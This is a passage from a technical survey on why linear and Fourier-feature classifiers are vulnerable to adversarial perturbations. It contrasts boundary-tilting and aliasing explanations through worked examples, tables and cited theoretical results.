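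When q = 1.25, a small experiment could mislead. With 100 training inputs, the classifier makes no mistakes and cannot be fooled. With 1,000, its test error is only 0.08%, but a perturbation of 0.001 fools it at every input. The model also increases the number of features from 10,000 to a million and changes how strongly the weighting favours the constant, and these changes, rather than the extra training inputs, cause the fragility. If the features and their weights stayed fixed, adding training inputs would leave each feature with fewer aliases, and more of the signal would survive.

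### Random inputs and other features

Real training data are not evenly spaced. Exact aliases and a closed formula depend on even spacing, so both are lost when the inputs are random. Muthukumar and colleagues noted in 2019 that the closest two of n random points are only about 1/n² apart, whereas evenly spaced points are about 1/n apart.

Narang and colleagues therefore tested random training inputs in simulations, with p = 2 and the same features and weights. Adversarial examples appeared at about the survival that the formula predicts, though the change was more gradual. In close-up plots with 60 training inputs and q = 1.45, the learned function dipped below zero beside the training points whether the inputs were random or evenly spaced.

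The robust error at a perturbation of 1/n no longer reached 100% but approached 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Suppose that every training input has a dip very close to it on both sides. A perturbation of up to 1/n then succeeds if some training input lies within 1/n of the point under attack. That window is 2/n wide, out of a total range of 2, so each training input falls inside it with probability 1/n. All n of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which tends to 1/e, or 37%. The same reasoning gives a robust error of about 86% for a perturbation of 2/n and 95% for 3/n. Random spacing leaves some wide gaps in which an input is safe from the smallest perturbations, but slightly larger ones succeed on most of these inputs.

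This calculation is a heuristic, as its originators say, because it assumes that every randomly placed training input has dips beside it. The plots support this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

The researchers also replaced the sines and cosines with Legendre polynomials, which, like the Fourier features, are orthogonal over the interval from −1 to 1. When the training inputs were evenly spaced, the learned function again had a spike at each input with dips alongside, and looked much like the Dirichlet kernel. As the training set grew, the test error fell for every q they tried, including values at which it would have risen with independent features. The robust error showed a similar jump. These results come only from simulations, and there is no theorem for polynomials.

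### Random sums of waves

Each Fourier feature is either the true feature or pure distraction, unlike most features used in practice. Narang and colleagues therefore built a second model, in which every feature contains a little of both. Each new feature, called a random Fourier sum, is the sum of all d Fourier features after each is multiplied by a random, normally distributed number. The variance of that number is W for the constant and about 1 for every wave. The classifier is then the minimum-norm interpolator on these sums. It resembles a neural network whose early layers have random weights and in which only the last layer is trained.

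As the number of sums grows, the test error shows double descent. It peaks when there are just enough features to fit every label, then falls again as more are added. In simulations with 40 training inputs and p = 2, the squared, test and robust errors all approached their values for the original Fourier features. If the robust error for those features is already 100%, adding more sums cannot reduce it.

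A weighted sum of the random sums is also a weighted sum of the original waves, so one can calculate how much weight the classifier effectively places on each wave. With a very large number of random sums, their randomness averages out and these effective weights approach the ones derived above, which is why the two models converge. Both then place a small weight on the constant, equal weights on its aliases and almost none on the rest. In an example with 8 training inputs and 65 waves, the researchers plotted the effective weights and saw them settle into this pattern as they added random sums.

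They also proved the convergence for evenly spaced inputs and q above 1. They first had to show that the functions come close to each other over the whole interval, because a tiny difference between them can change a label wherever the score is close to zero. With p = 2 and q = 1.5, the proof requires the number of sums to grow faster than n^11 for the test errors to agree and faster than n^10 for the robust errors. For n = 40 training inputs, n^11 is more than 10^17. The simulations came close to the limit with far fewer sums, so the true requirement is probably much weaker.

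When there are far fewer sums than waves, the randomness doesn't average out. The classifier also places weight on waves that are not aliases of the constant, and their contributions are not concentrated near the training inputs. Narang and colleagues used 30 training inputs and 901 waves, and measured how far each misclassified point was from the nearest training input. Almost all the mistakes were very close to a training input when there were many sums, but they were as likely to be anywhere else when there were very few, much as one would expect from independent features.

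Adversarial examples persisted in that case too. Localisation therefore determines where the mistakes are and how rare they can be, but a classifier can be fragile without it. So far, the evidence for the case with few sums comes only from simulations.

### What the dips depend on

The model convincingly isolates one cause of fragility, as intended. High-dimensional inputs, wrong labels and the lack of a true rule cannot explain the fragility, because the model excludes all three. Narang and colleagues conclude that the fragility comes from how training chooses among the functions that fit the data. They consider this result optimistic because a training method is easier to change than the data.

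Their hypothesis blamed a poorly fitted function, but the dips have a more specific cause. The bi-level weighting treats all waves alike up to the highest frequency and then stops abruptly, and the dips come from this cut-off. To see this, suppose that the weighting of the waves declines steadily with frequency and approaches zero at the top, while the total for the aliases stays the same. The minimum-norm interpolator gives each alias a share in proportion to its weighting, so survival is still s. But the Dirichlet kernel gives way to another standard function, the Fejér kernel, which is never negative. The lowest possible score is then

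s − (1 − s)/m.

In the example with 100 training inputs, the lowest score is 0.091 − 0.018 = 0.073. The score is therefore positive everywhere, so the test error and the robust error are both zero, although nine-tenths of the signal is lost and the average squared error is above 0.8. For any q below p, the lowest score stays positive once n^(p−q) exceeds about 2.

Low survival leaves the classifier with little room for error, but an attack succeeds only if something also pulls the score down. In this model, the ripple from a sharp frequency cut-off does that, and the experiments with Legendre polynomials used the same two-level weighting. The gentler weighting looks especially good here because the target is constant, so all the spikes point in the same direction. The calculation above doesn't apply if the labels change along the interval or the training inputs are unevenly spaced.

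Wrong labels would add another source of fragility. An interpolator has to fit each wrong label, so it misclassifies every mislabelled training point. Narang and colleagues credit Belkin, Hsu and Mitra with an earlier result of this kind, which requires wrong labels. If 10 of the 100 training labels were wrong and those points were evenly spread, an attacker might have to move an input by up to 0.1 to reach one, whereas reaching a dip requires only a tenth of that.

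Spikes may even be necessary for accuracy when the data are noisy and the input has few dimensions. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) studied regression with kernel methods, which use feature maps like the one above, for inputs with a fixed number of dimensions. They proved, for many common kernels, that if a function fits the noise and is not much steeper than the minimum-norm interpolator, its error never falls to zero, however large the training set. They then designed kernels whose interpolators follow a smooth curve except for a very narrow spike at each training point, and showed that the error of these interpolators does tend to zero as the training set grows.

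Haas and colleagues also added a small, rapid oscillation to the units of a neural network and trained it on 15 noisy points from a circle. The network fitted every point and predicted new ones almost as well as possible, whereas an ordinary network that fitted the same points predicted new ones badly. The researchers did not test any attacks. But like the Fourier classifier, a function that stays accurate by confining its errors to narrow spikes will change sharply when an attacker moves an input onto one.

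Some evidence suggests that exact fitting also harms robustness more than accuracy outside these constructed cases. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) tracked a neural network during training on a regression task. As the training error fell, the ordinary prediction error rose only slightly, if at all, while the error under attack rose much more. This is consistent with the Fourier model, but the network could have become fragile in some way other than developing dips near its training points.

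## Where do the two accounts agree and where do they differ?

In the geometric account, a classifier is vulnerable because its boundary is tilted, while in the signal-processing account it is vulnerable because signal has been lost. If an attacker can change the features directly, these are the same fault, and one can calculate the tilt from the amount of signal lost. The accounts differ when the attacker can change only the input to a feature map. In that case, neither the boundary's angle nor the distance to it in feature space determines whether an attack will succeed.

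### The angle and the survival

A short calculation gives the link. Suppose that the true weights w⋆ fit every training label exactly, and let w be the minimum-norm interpolator. Both vectors give each training input the same score, so their difference, w⋆ − w, gives each of them a score of zero. The difference is therefore perpendicular to every training input. Since w is a combination of training inputs, the difference is perpendicular to w as well. The vectors w, w⋆ − w and w⋆ thus form a right-angled triangle with w⋆ as its longest side, and the angle θ between the learned and true weights satisfies

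cos θ = ‖w‖ / ‖w⋆‖.

Survival, S, is the fraction of w⋆ that remains in w. The part of w along w⋆ has length ‖w‖ cos θ, so

S = ‖w‖ cos θ / ‖w⋆‖ = cos² θ.

The cosine of the deviation angle is the square root of survival. The argument does not depend on how the features vary or how many there are.

In the two-class example, with 100 training examples and 10,000 features, S is 0.24, so the cosine is 0.49 and the angle is 61°. A classifier that used only the strong feature would leave every example 5.6 from the boundary. Multiplying by the cosine gives a typical distance of 2.8 for new examples. A consistent attack cannot change the strong feature, which raises the distance to 2.8/sin 61°, or 3.2. The input has a length of about 100, so the attacker needs to change it by only 3%. This changes each noise feature by about 0.03 on average, compared with a standard deviation of 1.

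The same calculation for the other two values of q gives these results.

| q | Survival | Angle | Distance with the true weights | Typical distance | Typical consistent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 18° | 32 | 30 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 0.24 | 61° | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.75 | 0.03 | 80° | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Restricting the attacker to consistent perturbations makes a large difference at q = 0.5 and almost none at q = 1.75. Under the condition of Vilucchio and colleagues, a consistent attack must be 1/sin θ = 1/√(1 − S) times as long as an unrestricted one. This ratio is close to 1 when little of the signal survives, because the shortest unrestricted attack then barely changes the true feature.

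### Accuracy and distance

The last column of the table is also the ratio of survival, S, to contamination, C, which Muthukumar and colleagues call the effective signal-to-noise ratio for classification. Each noise feature has variance 1, so C equals the length of the noise weights. A typical new example has a score of S, and the attacker, who has to cancel it using the noise weights alone, needs a perturbation of length S/C.

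A single number, 3.16 at q = 1.25, therefore determines both the test error and the typical size of a consistent attack. The classifier errs when the noise falls 3.16 standard deviations below its mean, and a perturbation of length 3.16 brings a typical example to the boundary. Any classifier that is 99% accurate in this example must have a typical consistent distance of at least 2.3. The classifier is easy to fool only in the sense that 3.16 is small compared with 100.

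An accurate classifier can have a much shorter distance only if the noise features vary less. If their standard deviation is τ, the consistent distance is τ·S/C, while the error rate still depends only on S/C. With τ = 0.01, the distance is a hundred times shorter than with τ = 1, at the same accuracy. Boundary tilting works this way. Large weights on features that hardly vary produce little contamination, but they let a small perturbation change the classifier's score a lot. Tanay and Griffin reach a similar conclusion without mentioning signal. They argue that, unless the data contain strong outliers, the distance from a class's mean to an accurate classifier's boundary must exceed the spread of that class along the weight vector. The boundary can therefore run very close to the data only where that spread is very small.

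In the earlier example with a million noise features, τ is 0.05 and S/C is about 4, which gives the distance of 0.2 found there.

The training margin overstates how far new examples lie from the boundary. A training example has a score of 1 and a typical new example has a score of S, the survival, so their distances to the boundary are in the ratio 1 to S. In the two-class example, training examples lie 11.5 from the boundary, twice as far as they would with the true weights, and typical new examples lie 2.8 from it. The training margin equals 5.6/cos θ, so for a given true rule, a larger training margin means a larger tilt.

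(The angle here is the one between the learned and true weights, not the one that Tanay and Griffin measured from the training means.)

Wrong labels break the identity, because the true weights no longer fit the training data. If 10 of the 100 labels are wrong, survival in the two-class example falls to 0.19, which would correspond to an angle of 64° if the identity held. The actual angle is 68°, because the interpolator uses noise features to fit the wrong labels, and this tilts the boundary further than the loss of signal alone would. The typical consistent distance falls from 3.16 to 2.25. Survival no longer determines the angle, so one needs to measure both to work out how large an attack must be.

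### The same margin in another space

The Fourier classifier uses 10,001 features computed from a single number. With 100 evenly spaced training inputs and q = 1.5, its survival is 0.091. The constant function fits all the labels exactly, so the identity applies and gives an angle of 72° in feature space.

The minimum-norm interpolator also has the largest possible margin in feature space. Shifting all the training inputs by one gap leaves the set unchanged, because every wave repeats after the full range. Averaging a classifier over all such shifts therefore gives every training input the same score without lengthening the weights. So the shortest weights that give every training input a score of at least 1 must give each a score of exactly 1, which makes them the weights of the minimum-norm interpolator.

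The classifier's weight vector has length 0.135, so a training input, with a score of 1, lies 7.4 from the boundary in feature space. A typical test input has a score of 0.08 and lies about 0.6 from the boundary.

Someone who can change only the input can still move the features much farther than 0.6, the distance to the boundary. If the input changes by δ, the squared distance between the old and new feature vectors is the sum of 2 − 2cos(kπδ) over the 5,000 frequencies k. At δ = 0.01, the cosines cancel and the sum is 10,000, so the features move by 100, about 160 times the distance to the boundary.

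For much smaller changes, the features move about 640,000 times as far as the input. Dividing 0.6 by this factor gives an input change of about one millionth. Any change smaller than that cannot move the feature vector as far as the boundary, so the typical input is safe. But this is only a lower limit. A typical input actually needs a change of about 0.004, more than four thousand times larger, because the feature vector moves almost entirely parallel to the boundary.

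Vilucchio and colleagues give an exact conversion for linear feature maps. Suppose an input z produces the features Fz plus some noise, where F is a fixed matrix, and the true class depends on w⋆·z. For an attacker who changes z, the effective weights are Fᵀw instead of w. For an ℓ2 attack, the consistent distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the part of Fᵀw perpendicular to w⋆. They note that this distance can be larger or smaller than the distance in feature space. If F doubles every coordinate of the input, for example, it is half the distance in feature space.

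The same conversion explains why Tanay and Griffin's penalty on large weights failed on whitened digits. Whitening divides distances along a direction with standard deviation τ by τ, and converting back to pixels multiplies them by τ, so a large margin along a direction with small τ can be small in pixels. The two accounts agree that a margin protects only against attacks in the space where it is measured.

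Converting the margin is enough for linear maps, but a comparison of four classifiers shows that it isn't enough for the Fourier map. The last row uses the gentler weighting of the waves, without the sharp cut-off.

| Classifier | Survival | Angle | Typical distance in feature space | Typical change needed by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class, q = 1.25, features attacked | 0.24 | 61° | 2.8 | 2.8 |
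| Fourier, q = 1.25, input attacked | 0.24 | 61° | 1.9 | No attack exists |
| Fourier, q = 1.5, input attacked | 0.091 | 72° | 0.6 | 0.004 |
| Fourier, q = 1.5, gentler weighting, input attacked | 0.091 | 72° | 0.5 | No attack exists |

The bottom two classifiers have the same survival, angle and training margin, but the one with the sharp cut-off can be fooled at every input, while the one with the gentler weighting cannot be fooled. The second lies slightly closer to its boundary in feature space, so these geometric measurements do not distinguish the vulnerable classifier from the robust one. The two classifiers differ in the path the feature vector follows as the input moves. That path crosses the boundary beside each training input with the sharp cut-off, but always stays on the correct side with the gentler weighting.

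### Flat boundaries and pockets

The table is also relevant to an older disagreement. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might form pockets that almost never appear in a test set but lie close to every input. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin used the comparison to construct a classifier that labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number chosen at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier is almost never wrong, even though every number has errors arbitrarily close to it.

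Their objection was that nobody had explained why training would produce anything so strange. They offered the tilted boundary as a simpler alternative.

In the Fourier example, both descriptions of the errors are accurate. The boundary is flat in feature space, and all the errors lie beyond it. In the input space, the same errors form narrow pockets beside the training inputs, and these pockets cover 1.7% of the range. Aliasing explains how training produces these errors, at least in this model.

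In the geometric account, boundary tilting preserves accuracy because the data hardly vary along the direction of the tilt. The same is true of most of the data for the Fourier classifier, which tilts towards its aliases. Along a unit vector in that direction, three-quarters of all inputs lie within 0.26 of zero, while training inputs lie at 7.1. The variance of the features along this direction is still ½, the same as for any single wave, because a few extreme values account for most of it. Judged by variance alone, the tilt should therefore do a lot of damage. Tanay and Griffin's argument about spread excluded strong outliers, and here the neighbourhoods of the training inputs are the outliers.

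### The accounts side by side

| | Geometric account | Signal-processing account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause named | The boundary tilts into directions along which the data hardly vary, often to fit unusual training points | There are too few examples to tell the true feature from its aliases, so training spreads the signal over both |
| Space in which distance is measured | The space of the numbers that the weights multiply | The input space, if a feature map comes before the weights |
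| Role of dimension | More dimensions can offer more directions to tilt into, but are not enough by themselves | The number of features per training example matters, and the input can have a single dimension |
| Where adversarial examples lie | Beyond a flat boundary, in the same direction from every member of a class | Beside the training inputs in the Fourier model; in no special place relative to them if the features are independent |
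| Need for wrong labels | None in principle, though wrong labels can cause very large tilts | None |
| Remedy implied | Penalise large weights, in the space that the attacker can change | Favour the true feature more strongly, collect more examples per feature, or weight the features so that the aliases cause no dips |

The causes in the first row are compatible. A tilt describes where the boundary ended up, and undersampling and fitting outliers are two possible reasons it ended up there.

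The cause of the tilt affects which remedies work. A softer margin can undo a tilt that comes from fitting outliers, as it did for Tanay and Griffin's half-random images. In the two-class example, a penalty on the squared length of the weights would shorten the weight vector but barely change its direction, because the noise part of the weights comes equally from all 100 examples, not from a few outliers whose influence could be reduced.

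### Is the direct attack too powerful?

Narang and colleagues consider direct attacks on the features unrealistically powerful. The two-class example supports this objection. Suppose the attacker can change only 100 of the 9,999 noise features, chosen at random. These account for about 1% of the squared length of the noise weights, so the consistent distance rises from 3.2 to about 32. The attacker would have to move each of the 100 features by about 3.2 standard deviations, which would be easy to notice. With 1,000 features, the distance is 10, or about a third of a standard deviation per feature. The attack is hard to notice only because it is spread over thousands of features that the attacker can adjust individually.

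Some attackers do have this freedom. A linear image classifier applies its weights directly to the pixels, and someone who can edit an image can edit any pixel. In the MNIST experiments, the attacker also had no more directions than there were training examples. The objection therefore counts against conclusions about computed features, such as the waves in the Fourier model, but not against Tanay and Griffin's results on digits.

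The objection to direct attacks on features also helps the signal-processing account less than one might expect. The main theorems on survival and contamination are proved for Muthukumar and colleagues' independent features, which have no lower-dimensional input behind them. Anyone who rejects direct attacks on features therefore has to set aside the simplest case of both accounts.

### Is the Fourier model too special?

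The Fourier model can be criticized as too narrow, because its input is a single number, its true label never changes, its training inputs are evenly spaced, and its features are pure waves. Narang and colleagues partly address this with simulations on random training inputs, Legendre polynomials and random sums of waves, where adversarial examples also appeared. They also say that their findings extend empirically to inputs with more than one dimension.

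They could also say that the model is special on purpose. Even an artificial example can refute a general claim, and this one refutes the claim that fragility requires a high-dimensional input or wrong labels.

But the complaint is stronger when the model is used to show what usually happens. All the simulations use the two-level weighting, and the last row of the four-classifier table shows how much the results depend on it. The simulations do not show how often the features people actually use behave like this, which is a separate empirical question.

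### Observations that could separate them

If the attacker changes the features directly and the true weights fit the labels, measuring the angle, the survival or the size of the attack cannot favour one account over the other, because each of these numbers determines the other two. More training data would not distinguish the accounts either. Both predict that increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 in the two-class example, with the same 10,000 features, raises survival from 0.24 to 0.76 and reduces the angle from 61° to 29°. Perturbations that look like random noise are also consistent with both accounts, since they can come from a tilt into directions of low variance or from weights built from the noise in the training examples.

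Three simple tests give different results for the two worked examples. One is to keep moving the input in the same direction after its label has flipped. In the two-class example, this never restores the correct label. In the Fourier example, a training input becomes misclassified after a move of 0.00022 and is correctly classified again at 0.00036.

The two examples also differ in whether a perturbation can be reused. In the two-class example, adding the same consistent perturbation of length 5 causes the classifier to mislabel about 97% of new examples in the positive class. In the Fourier example, adding the same number to every input leaves the test error at 1.7%, whatever the number is, because it moves as many inputs out of the dips as into them. The attacker therefore has to choose a perturbation for each input separately.

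Another test is to measure how far the errors lie from the training inputs, as Narang and colleagues did for their random sums of waves. A tilted flat boundary gives no reason to expect errors to cluster near the training inputs. Finding no clusters would prove little, though, because the classifiers with few sums were fragile without them.

These tests mostly show whether the boundary is flat in the space that the attacker controls. A curved boundary could have other causes, so a more direct test of aliasing is to remove the aliases and retrain. In the Fourier example, 50 of the 10,001 features are aliases of the constant. Without them, the minimum-norm interpolator puts all its weight on the constant, survival rises from 0.091 to 1, and no attack can succeed. Deleting 50 of the other waves would change nothing. In the two-class example, deleting any 50 noise features raises survival only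 from 0.240 to 0.241, because they all contribute about equally.

With evenly spaced inputs, it is easy to work out which features to delete, but with random inputs an alias is usually a combination of many features and depends on the particular training set. An experimenter could still compare two weightings of the same features, one with a sharp cut-off and one without, chosen to give equal survival. If fragility depends only on the angle in feature space, both classifiers should be equally vulnerable. If it comes from ripples like those in the Fourier model, the classifier with the sharp cut-off should be more vulnerable, and its errors should lie closer to the training inputs.

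## Does adding features make a linear classifier more or less robust?

In the earlier examples, extra features improved accuracy under bi-level weighting, brought the boundary closer when they were pure noise, and made no difference with random Fourier sums once the robust error had reached 100%. These effects differ partly because of what the new features contain and partly because of how one measures the attacker's budget as features are added.

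### Attacks on regression

The simplest results are for regression, where the target y is a number instead of a class. Let p be the number of features and n the number of training examples. (This p is unrelated to the exponent in bi-level weighting.) An attacker with budget ε can move the prediction w·x by up to ε‖w‖∗. Moving it that far away from y increases the absolute error from |y − w·x| to |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗.

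From this, Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive bounds that need only two numbers. If E is the average squared error without an attack, the average squared error under attack is at least

E + ε²‖w‖∗²

and at most (√E + ε‖w‖∗)², which is never more than twice as large. A model that predicts well is therefore easy to attack only if its weights have a large dual norm.

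Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². Let r be the length of the true weights, which stays the same as p grows. Once p exceeds n, the squared ℓ2 length of the minimum-norm interpolator is about

r²·n/p + σ²/(p/n − 1).

Both terms shrink as p grows, so an ℓ2 attacker has less effect. The table gives the results for r² = 2, σ² = 1 and a budget of ε = 2.

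| Features per example | Squared length of w | Error without attack | Error under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 9.6 to 16 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 11 to 21 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 2.9 | 4.2 to 8.0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 3.1 to 4.3 |
| Always predicting zero | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With ten features per example, the model does better under attack than with a tenth of a feature per example, although its ordinary error is almost three times as high. The last row makes this less impressive. Adding features brings the interpolator closer to a model that always predicts zero, and attacks can't change that model's predictions because it ignores its input.

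Even this gain disappears under an ℓ∞ attack. If the p weights resemble independent normal draws, their ℓ1 norm is about 0.8√p times their ℓ2 norm. The factor √p cancels the shrinkage in the ℓ2 norm, so without noise the ℓ1 norm stays near 0.8r√n however many features there are. Ribeiro and Schön observed this in simulations but state the general rule as a conjecture.

### Which budget to hold fixed

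An input with p features of variance 1 has a length of about √p, so if ε stays fixed while p grows, the attacker's largest allowed perturbation becomes smaller relative to the input.

Ribeiro and Schön consider two alternatives, in which the budget grows either like √p, in proportion to the input's Euclidean length, or like √(log p), in proportion to its largest coordinate. (They shrink the features instead of enlarging the budget, which has the same effect.) If n stays fixed and p is much larger, the largest change the attacker can make to the prediction behaves as follows:

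| Budget | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Shrinks like 1/√p | Stays constant |
| In proportion to the largest coordinate | Shrinks like √(log p / p) | Grows like √(log p) |
| In proportion to the input's length | Stays constant | Grows like √p |

The same model can thus become more or less vulnerable as p grows, depending on the row and column. The bottom right entry, which gives the most alarming result, combines a budget based on ℓ2 length with an attack measured in ℓ∞. Ribeiro and Schön call this a mismatch and find it implicit in influential arguments, including that of Goodfellow and colleagues.

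One of their examples shows the mismatch. Let y have variance 1, and let each of 10,000 features equal y/100 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Adding up the features and dividing by 100 predicts y with an average squared error of only 0.0001. Yet adding 0.01 to every feature moves the prediction by 1, which is y's standard deviation. With a million features, the prediction would be more accurate, and the same step would move it by 10. But the features would then typically vary by only about 0.0014, so a step of 0.01 would no longer be small.

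Features like these are useful because each is another noisy view of the same quantity. Ribeiro and Schön also simulated a version with 20 hidden quantities and 200 training examples, keeping the input's length constant. Once features outnumbered examples, adding more reduced both the ordinary error and the error under ℓ2 attack, but the error under ℓ∞ attack rose in proportion to p.

### Why classifiers gain less from shorter weights

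These results do not carry over directly to classifiers. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, so reducing ‖w‖ increases this distance only if |w·x| shrinks proportionally less.

For independent normal features with variance 1, an input's signed distance from the boundary, w·x/‖w‖, is a standard normal variable for every w. Half of all inputs therefore lie within 0.67 of the boundary, however many features there are. The regression model in the first table became more robust to ℓ2 attacks with extra features, but a classifier that used the sign of its predictions would become less accurate and no more robust. If the training values contain no noise, survival is n/p, so with ten times as many features as training examples, the learned weights lie at 72° to the true ones and the sign is wrong for 40% of new inputs.

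Under an ℓ∞ attack, the classifier becomes easier to fool, because the necessary step shrinks like 1/√p, as it did with weights of ±1.

### Hidden causes and noisy features

Real features are rarely independent. Thousands of pixels may depend on a few facts about an object and the light falling on it, and someone who alters the object can change the pixels only in certain combinations. Vilucchio and colleagues study such cases with the linear feature map described earlier, x = Fz plus noise. Here z is a list of d hidden causes, and the sign of w⋆·z gives the label. The classifier's input x is a list of p features, which the attacker can change only by changing z.

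In the main version with p ≥ d, the first d features are the hidden causes plus noise, and the rest are pure noise. Each cause has variance 1/d, and the noise in each feature has variance 1/p. The total amount of noise therefore stays the same as p grows, which leaves less of it on the informative features. "Adding features" in this model also means measuring the causes more precisely. (Vilucchio and colleagues report the same behaviour when F is a random matrix.)

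They measure three errors:

- The robust error, as before, allows any perturbation within the budget.
- The consistent robust error allows only perturbations that leave the true score w⋆·z unchanged.
- The consistent boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before such a perturbation.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong. Consistent attacks flip 200 of the other 900, and unrestricted attacks flip 350. The consistent boundary error is then 20%, the consistent robust error 30% and the robust error 45%. The consistent robust error always exceeds the consistent boundary error by the ordinary test error, here 10%, because it also counts the inputs that were misclassified before any attack.

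Vilucchio and colleagues trained classifiers on attacked examples and chose the best settings for each case. As p/n rose over the range they plotted, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed about constant or rose slightly. The consistent robust error fell, falling faster when there were more examples per hidden cause. Since the consistent boundary error did not fall, this improvement must have come from better ordinary accuracy. More training data reduced all three errors, but no single ratio of features to causes was best for every amount of data.

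They also tested real images of 0s and 1s from MNIST, and of sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They labeled the images with a linear rule in a space of computed features so that they could tell which attacks were consistent. The consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of examples.

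For extreme overparameterisation, where p/n tends to infinity and n/d is fixed, they derive the opposite trends for ℓ2 attacks. The consistent robust error eventually rises and the consistent boundary error falls. They suggest that this dependence on the regime may explain why experiments on large networks disagree.

This limit may be wrong. In their formulas, the learned weights lose all alignment with w⋆, so the ordinary test error tends to 50%. But under a strong penalty on large weights, the learned weights are roughly the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With two examples per hidden cause, the part of that sum on the informative features stays at about 42° to w⋆ however large p becomes. The weights on the pure-noise features contribute less to a new input's score as p grows, because each of those features varies less. The test error should therefore settle near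 23%. The trends over the plotted range do not depend on this limit, and simulations support them, but the reversal needs an independent check.

### Weights that the attacker cannot reach

An attacker who changes z to z + δ changes the score by w·Fδ. Weights on the pure-noise features don't affect this change, because those features don't depend on the causes. These weights still contribute to the score, so they can enlarge |w·x| in the condition for a consistent attack without giving the attacker more influence.

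Consider an example with d = 100 causes and p = 10,000 features, where the weights on the informative features have length 1 and lie at 30° to w⋆. The attacker's budget is 0.1, a tenth of the typical length of z. If the weights on the 9,900 noise features have a total length of 10, those features contribute as much variance to the score as the causes do.

| Length of the weights on noise features | Test error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error |
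|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| 10 | 29% | 15% | 44% |

The noise pushes typical scores further from zero, and the attacker cannot counteract it, so fewer inputs change from right to wrong under attack. By that measure, the boundary error, the second classifier is safer, but it makes more mistakes both with and without an attack.

With a million features, noise weights of the same length would add only about 1% to the variance of the score. They could still help fit difficult training labels, so the other weights could align more closely with w⋆. Vilucchio and colleagues relate this to benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well.

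All this assumes that the attacker controls only the causes. In the two-class example with 10,000 features, the attacker could change the features directly, and the weights on noise features made the classifier vulnerable.

### How many examples per feature?

For direct attacks, the ratio of examples to features matters more than either number alone. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, study two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around the means μ and −μ. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the robust error of a linear classifier is

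Φ((ε‖w‖∗ − w·μ)/‖w‖).

They let n and p grow together and find a sharp threshold for n/p. Below the threshold, there is almost certainly a hyperplane through the origin with every training point on the correct side and more than ε away, while above it there is almost certainly none. For ℓ2 attacks and means of length 2, their formula gives these thresholds.

| Budget ε | Threshold, in examples per feature | Lowest robust error of any linear classifier on new points |
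|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 50% |

When there are more than about 2.3 times as many features as training examples, a linear classifier can keep every training point at a distance of more than 2 from the boundary. But no linear classifier can withstand attacks of that size on more than half of new points. When features are plentiful, classifying every attacked training example correctly is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

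More training examples help by bringing the weights closer to μ. At ε = 1, a classifier whose weights are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, has a test error of 14% and a robust error of 47% when there are ten features per example. With ten examples per feature, these fall to 2.4% and 16%, close to the best possible. Adding features that carry no information lowers the ratio of examples to features and makes both errors worse. Informative features also lower the ratio, but they move the class means further apart, which can offset the harm.

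Under an ℓ∞ attack, robustness can require far more examples than accuracy does. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each shifted by +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A single training example, multiplied by its label, already gives weights with a test error of about 0.004%. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small class signal in each one adds up over 10,000 features and outweighs the noise. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.5 can exploit the noise in all the weights at once, which makes the robust error practically 100%. Averaging four examples reduces it to about 71%, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.4%.

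The gap widens with the dimension p. If the standard deviation of the noise grows like p^(1/4), one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. To withstand a fixed step, averaging must reduce the noise in each weight to about the size of the signal, which takes a number of examples proportional to the noise variance, or √p. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that every learning method needs about √p examples in this model, up to a logarithmic factor, so the requirement is not specific to averaging.

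Counting attacks that change the true class can make extra data look less useful than it is. *A high dimensional statistical model for adversarial training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact robust error for labels that follow the sign of w⋆·x. According to Vilucchio and colleagues, the consistent robust error, which leaves out attacks that change the true class, has the same formula for an ℓ2 attack but with a smaller budget, ε sin θ, where θ is the angle between the learned and true weights. For inputs of length about 1 and a budget of 1/√p, the errors are as follows.

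| Angle θ | Test error | Robust error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| 45° | 25% | 71% | 58% |
| 10° | 5.6% | 68% | 15% |
| 0° | 0 | 68% | 0 |

More examples per feature reduce the angle between the learned and true weights, but even the true weights have a robust error of 68%, because the attacker can move that share of inputs into the other class. In the classifiers that Vilucchio and colleagues trained, both errors started at the same value, and the consistent error fell faster as the amount of training data grew.

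(An ℓ∞ attack with a step of 1/p per coordinate has the same ℓ2 length, but it moves the score only about 80% as far, because it follows the signs of the weights and ignores their sizes.)

### Model size and smoothness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a more general reason to want many weights. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope that the score has anywhere. Take inputs of length about 1, spread over d dimensions as evenly as points on a sphere. If a model with p adjustable weights fits n noisy labels more closely than the true rule does, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

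√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the labels with a bounded slope therefore takes about nd weights, d times as many as fitting them at all.

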